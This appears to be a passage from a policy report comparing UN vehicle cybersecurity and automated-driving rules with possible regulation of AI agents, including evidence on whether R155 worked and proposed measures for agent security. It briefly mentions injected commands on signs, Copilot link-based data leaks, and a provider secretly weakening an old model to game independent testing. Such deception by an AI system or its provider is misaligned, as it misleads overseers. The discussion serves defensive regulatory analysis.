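On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted rules for cars that drive themselves (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). There are two texts, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also for countries that don't, including the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country then starts its own process for adopting the global text into national law, but can decline to adopt it if it gives reasons.

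R185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

UN News (2026) reports that the rules require makers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system and to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global version, which calls for simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. The maker brings the results together in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can do the whole job of driving safely. After sale, the maker must monitor and report on the vehicles' performance.

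A safety case suits learned components better than a short list of tests, because the maker has to explain why its evidence covers situations it did not test. But the authority then has more to judge, and a persuasive argument can still be wrong. Monitoring after sale provides a check, and makers can learn from warning signs before anyone is hurt. One such sign is the distance to the vehicle ahead. In research that the European Commission presented to the UN group, this distance could be used to tell a randomly chosen crash from a randomly chosen case of normal driving about 88 percent of the time.

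The new rules rely partly on existing ones for security. The UN's cyber security task force reviewed the relevant requirements in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would have makers report any cyber threat to a safety-relevant control unit and align those reports with R155 where it applies. The proposal would delete "ADS control channel manipulated" from the examples of reportable incidents. A narrow reading of the new wording could exclude an altered road sign, because the control unit that acts on the sign is working properly.

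Another part of the guidance may cover cases that the security wording misses. According to a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would not steer into oncoming traffic because of three stickers, or obey a command taped to a lamp post. A car that did either would fall short of the standard, whether or not anyone called it a cyber attack. The standard is less helpful for the 35 mph sign if Mobileye is right that people could misread it too.

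R185 covers automated driving systems, so it does not apply to the voice assistant in a car that a person drives. That assistant remains under R155, whose list of threats is incomplete.

### When one model does all the driving

Older automated cars use separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route between them. An end-to-end system uses one AI model for everything from the camera image to the driving decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that such systems adapt well to traffic and need fewer detailed maps. Japan also said that it is hard to see how they reach a decision, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the problems, then considering special requirements, and only then amending the rules.

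The group that will work on the second phase was due to hold its first meeting on 7 December and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Its mandate requires proposals to be technology-neutral, which will make it awkward to write a rule for one kind of AI model.

The Netherlands proposes regulating the maker's organisation instead. Its proposed AI management system would be added to those for cyber security and software updates, and would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that makers would not need a new approval for each model update. That would save a lot of work, but the proposal would be safer if it also required makers to repeat a set of attacks on every new version and report if it performed worse than the last.

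A British paper written with the Vehicle Certification Agency describes how an authority might approve a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers without repeating every audit. The likely difficulties it lists are dividing the requirements, suppliers withholding information, and unclear legal responsibility. Companies that build agents on somebody else's model face these difficulties too.

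### What a bounded domain makes possible

The vehicle field now has a method for hazards that arise without a fault, guidance on evidence for learned components and, if R185 takes effect, a duty to make a case that the vehicle is safe and keep checking this on the road. But R155 still has no separate entry for inputs crafted to fool a model, and rules for end-to-end driving are years away.

Much of this progress depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated car is meant to drive, such as certain motorways, in dry weather, up to a given speed. The UN's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, covers how makers should describe the domain. The domain limits what the safety case has to prove. Leaving it is also one of the reasons a British paper on the new rules lists for a car to bring itself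 to a "mitigated risk condition", which usually means stopping in its lane, on the hard shoulder or in a parking space.

Road signs show how much the limit helps. A car has to obey these instructions from strangers, so its maker cannot train it to treat all outside text only as information. But official signs come from a short published list, so software can discard any other writing before it influences the steering, although the car would then ignore a handwritten notice of a real diversion. A mail assistant has no such list, because a legitimate request can take any form.

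Evidence from use is also stronger for cars than for AI agents. Most roads do not change in response to a car's weaknesses, so a million uneventful kilometres are good evidence about the next million. That inference no longer holds once somebody starts altering signs. An agent that reads mail from strangers faces attackers who adapt as part of its normal operation.

A convincing safety case and a reliable way to recognise when the system should stop both require a bounded domain, but organisational duties such as naming who is responsible, assessing risks and investigating incidents do not. A company can create such a domain for a narrow agent. For example, an agent that pays invoices could accept only a fixed form with a supplier number, an amount and a date, pay only into accounts that staff have already checked, and pass everything else to a person. Its owner could test it much as a carmaker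 tests a motorway pilot. The personnel manager's assistant could not work this way, because she uses it to deal with messages that nobody can describe in advance.

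## Judging whether the vehicle rules have worked

R155 and R156 have applied to new types of car in the EU since July 2022, long enough to look for results. There is good evidence that R155 changed which cars manufacturers sell in Europe, but hardly any direct evidence on whether it made cars harder to attack.

Direct evidence of whether the rules have worked would require testers with the same skills, time and equipment to attack similar cars designed before and after the rules, or the European version of a car and a version sold where R155 doesn't apply. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025) compares what is covered by 16 standards and regulations, including R155 and R156, but not how well cars built under them resist attack. It also finds that research on vehicle attacks often ignores how existing rules address those attacks.

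The effect of R156 is even harder to isolate because, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency, both regulations started on the same date. Carmakers also had their own reasons to improve security after the Jeep recall, so an improvement since 2022 would not by itself show that either regulation worked.

### Cars withdrawn from sale

In July 2024 the EU extended R155 to existing types of car, and several makers stopped selling older models there. *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* (Kaufmann, 2024) reported that Volkswagen was withdrawing the Up, a small car, and the Transporter T6.1 van, while Porsche was withdrawing the petrol Macan, the Boxster and the Cayman. Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, said compliance would have required a completely new electronic architecture, which would have been too expensive. Mercedes-Benz said the rules had no effect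 on its range.

Lists of the affected models differ. S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, checked nine models named in press reports and confirmed five: the three Porsches and the Audi R8 and TT. It did not confirm any Volkswagen, but Volkswagen's own statements are better evidence for the Up and the van. It is unclear how much longer Volkswagen would otherwise have sold the van. A Volkswagen spokeswoman told Kaufmann that it had only a short life left, but heise online's *VW Transporter and Caravelle T7* reports that the company said it could have sold the van for years.

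In 2025 Porsche delivered 16 percent fewer cars in Germany than the year before and 13 percent fewer in the rest of Europe, a combined drop of about 15,400 cars. It said one reason was that the EU's cybersecurity rules had caused gaps in the supply of the petrol Macan and the 718 series (the Boxster and Cayman). It still delivered 38,961 petrol Macans that year because it continued to offer the car in most markets outside the EU. Autocar's *UK keeps Porsches as EU cyber rules come in* (2024) reported that all three models would stay on sale in Britain.

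A large company gave up sales in its home market because of these rules, so control over market access is a strong incentive. But for an old design, leaving the market cost less than making the car more secure. The withdrawals did nothing to protect cars already on European roads or buyers elsewhere. They also don't show that the withdrawn cars were easy to attack, since an older car with few wireless connections may be harder to attack remotely than the connected car that replaces it.

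According to The Drive, Porsche could keep selling the Cayman GT4 RS and Boxster Spyder RS because it built so few of them. The Vehicle Certification Agency's dates suggest that this exemption was temporary, as the EU extended the rule to existing small-series approvals in July 2026.

The provider of an AI agent could leave a market even more easily, by blocking customers in that country. Unlike car owners, those customers would lose the product at once, and some might switch to an agent with weaker protection. An authority should therefore find out what former customers use instead before it counts a withdrawal as a success.

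### The Kia and Subaru flaws

Security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues found two serious flaws after R155 took effect. Both let an outsider operate cars through the carmaker's servers, without attacking the software in the cars. *Hacking Kia* describes a flaw that the team reported in June 2024. *Hacking Subaru*, published in January 2025, describes one in Starlink, Subaru's service for connected cars.

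| | Kia | Subaru |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker had to know | The car's licence plate | The licence plate, or the owner's surname and postcode |
| What the attacker could do | Locate, unlock and start many recent models, and obtain the owner's contact details | The same, and also read a year of the car's movements |
| Weak point | A dealer website that let outsiders register as dealers | A staff website that let outsiders reset an employee's password |
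| Markets | Probably the United States | United States, Canada and Japan |
| Did R155 apply? | Probably not | Only in Japan, and only to cars approved under it |
| Time from report to fix | 64 days | 16 hours |

Neither flaw let an attacker control the steering or brakes, and Curry reports that nobody exploited either maliciously. In both cases the researchers could add themselves to a car's account without the owner being notified.

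Curry does not say which market the Kia flaw affected, but his list uses American trim names and includes the Telluride, a large car that Kia builds mainly for North America. R155 does not apply in the United States, so the case shows what can go wrong without the regulation but provides little evidence about whether the regulation works.

Subaru is a better test, but only because R155 applies in Japan. Canada had only a voluntary self-assessment tool for manufacturers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The cars Curry located or unlocked were American, and he does not identify which Japanese models had R155 approval. The flaw shows that a maker subject to the regulation in one of its markets could still have a badly protected staff website, but we can't tell from a single case how many similar flaws the regulation prevented.

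Annex 5 of R155 already covered both flaws. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, entry 1.2 covers unauthorised internet access to a server that someone then uses to attack a vehicle, and entry 3.3 covers such access when it exposes vehicle data. The matching measure is security controls that minimise unauthorised access. A website that lets a stranger reset an employee's password does not meet that standard on any sensible reading.

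The problem is more likely enforcement. An authority tests a sample car, and that test would not reveal a weak staff website elsewhere in the company. Specialists also disagree about how far R155 extends. Oberti and colleagues assign the external computers that support a car mainly to NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important organisations, although R155's annex lists threats to servers. With this division, the vehicle team and the corporate IT team could each assume that the other had checked the website.

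R155 has another gap that affects dealers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK told the UN's cyber security task force in April 2026 that R155 requires makers to manage risks from suppliers but does not define how they should manage risks from organisations further down the chain. The UK was concerned about companies that operate automated cars, but dealers are also downstream of the maker. A company that deploys an AI agent is similarly downstream of the agent's developer, and it may have broader access rights than anyone upstream.

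Subaru's staff website also gave ordinary employees broad access. Curry notes that an employee in Texas could look up the billing details of a driver in California without causing alarm, because such searches were part of the job. Better passwords would have kept outsiders away but would not have limited what a dishonest employee could do.

A European case involved data instead of control of the cars. Hegyi and Erdődi report that in late 2024 Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, exposed location data from about 800,000 electric cars. Many of those cars were in Europe, but most were probably built before R155 applied to every new car, so the leak is weak evidence about the rule for new cars. It also shows that a server can hold data from cars of every age.

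### What authorities and manufacturers report about compliance

The best test of audit quality would be for two authorities to audit the same carmaker without seeing each other's results. The UN's workshops for authorities have instead focused on when one authority should accept another's work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's traffic safety laboratory reported in September 2022 that the main open question was when to accept foreign certificates for projects involving several brands and for vehicles built in stages by different companies. GlobalAutoRegs' *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation* (2025) shows that staged vehicles were still under discussion almost three years later. Germany's complaint about split approvals followed in 2026.

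These disputes show that authorities don't fully trust each other's audits, but they don't show which audits are too lenient. Audits probably vary somewhat, because each authority writes its own methods. For example, Italy's criteria for applying UNECE's regulation have their own rules on the composition and qualifications of audit teams.

R156 also has an administrative problem. According to a November 2025 action plan, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makers must be able to show compliance at several points in a car's life, not only when it goes on the market. The plan proposes a new numbering system for approvals that change with software updates. Authorities were therefore still working out how to record updates more than three years after the rule began to apply.

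There is little evidence on cost, and most of it comes from companies that have to pay. S&P Global Mobility estimates that adapting an existing model can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a very small car with few features. That $1 million would come to $2,000 per car for a maker that sells 500 cars, but only $50 per car if spread over 20,000, which would hardly end production of a popular model. This calculation supports the concern that fixed compliance costs hit small companies hardest, but it is only an illustration, not data on what small makers have paid. The redesign that Schäfer described would presumably cost far more than $1 million.

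Carmakers object most strongly to how long their duties last. In an entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), the German carmakers' association VDA calls it practically impossible to run a security management system for as long as any car of a type is still on the road. It wants a date after which makers would only have to watch for problems. An industry submission in the same register adds that makers must choose a car's hardware before they know what attacks it will face, and cannot always upgrade it after production ends.

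Both are lobbying documents, and carmakers would save money if the duty ended earlier. The point about hardware is still fair for cars, but it applies much less to a hosted agent, whose provider can replace the servers and the model without touching anything the customer owns.

Makers' reliance on suppliers also makes it hard to judge whether the rules have worked. Oberti and colleagues explain that when someone finds a weakness, companies struggle to judge how serious it is, because they do not consistently share their threat analyses and often keep the vehicle's full architecture secret. An audit can confirm that a maker has a procedure for reporting weaknesses to suppliers, but only a real incident or a realistic exercise would show whether the suppliers receive enough information to act.

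### Why counts of attacks are misleading

Counts of attacks on the car industry, which security companies often publish, are poor evidence of whether regulation works. Kaufmann cites a study that the German research institute Center of Automotive Management produced with Cisco, which sells network security. Its examples include a halt in Toyota's production after a suspected attack on a supplier, a theft of data from the parts maker Continental, and a hack that gave attackers control of some functions of a Tesla. Only the last was an attack on a car, so a count that combined all three could rise even while cars became more secure.

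Cisco sells protection, so it has little reason to leave out doubtful cases, though this does not make the study wrong. Counts based on news reports also over-represent famous brands and dramatic demonstrations, and they rise as more cars go online. Reports from researchers such as Curry add more incidents in which nobody was harmed.

Better monitoring, which R155 requires, also raises the published count. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in a year and companies detect 20 percent of them. After a new rule, attacks fall to 500 but companies detect 60 percent. The published count rises from 200 to 300 even though attacks have halved.

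### Measures for a regime that covers AI agents

An authority could avoid some of these problems by collecting figures for a year before its rule takes effect. It could then apply the rule in stages, for example to agents that make payments before agents that draft letters, and compare the two groups. Five measures would be useful, although a company could manipulate any of them.

| Measure | How a company could game it | How to make this harder |
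|---|---|---|
| Time to detect: from the harmful action until someone notices it | Search old records less, so that slow cases never come to light | Plant harmless test incidents and count how many the company finds |
| Time to contain: from detection until the attack no longer works | Block one wording of an attack and declare the problem solved | Have outsiders try variations |
| Repeat incidents: events with the same underlying cause | Describe each event as a new kind of problem | Let an independent body classify them by route and damage |
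| Share of configurations known | Count only the agents already on the company's list | Compare the list with network and payment records |
| Success rate of independent attackers | Hire weak attackers, or give them too little time | Let the authority choose the attackers and set their budget |

Average detection time can penalise companies that search their old records, as Anthropic did, because late discoveries raise the average. An authority can correct for this by planting incidents. If it plants 50 and the company finds 40 within a day, it should report "80 percent within a day" rather than an average over the 40, which would leave out the ten the company missed.

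The authority should record how many hours of service customers lost alongside containment time, because a company could contain problems quickly by switching off its agents at every alarm. Containment time can vary widely for similar flaws. Subaru took 16 hours and Kia took 64 days, although two cases are too few to explain the difference.

Repeat incidents show whether a company repairs causes or only symptoms. Curry's team found flaws in Kia's systems for car owners in 2023 and in its dealer website a year later, but the two sets of flaws may or may not have had the same cause. Microsoft's Copilot is a clearer case, because researchers got it to leak data through web links in 2024 and again in 2025. An assessor who classified incidents by route would count both as leaks through links and could ask why the first repair had been so narrow, even if the company argued that the second leak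 was different because the user no longer had to click.

The share of configurations that are known is difficult to calculate because nobody can count unknown agents directly. If network records show 60 agents at a company and the company's own list includes 45 of them, the list appears to cover about 75 percent. The true share may be lower, because some agents run entirely on outside services and leave no trace in the company's network. A company could also improve its result by treating very different agents as one configuration, so the authority has to define what counts as a separate configuration.

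The success rate of independent attackers comes closest to measuring security itself, but it also depends on the attackers' skill, which improves over time. If they succeed in 20 percent of scenarios two years in a row, the agent may not have improved, or it may have improved as fast as the attackers did. The second year's attackers should therefore also attack the first year's version. If they succeed in 50 percent of scenarios against the old version and 20 percent against the new one, the agent has become more secure.

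For a hosted agent, this requires the provider to keep the old version available to testers. The provider could secretly weaken the old version to make the new one look better. The authority can check for this by repeating some of the first year's attacks on the old version and seeing whether they succeed about as often as before.
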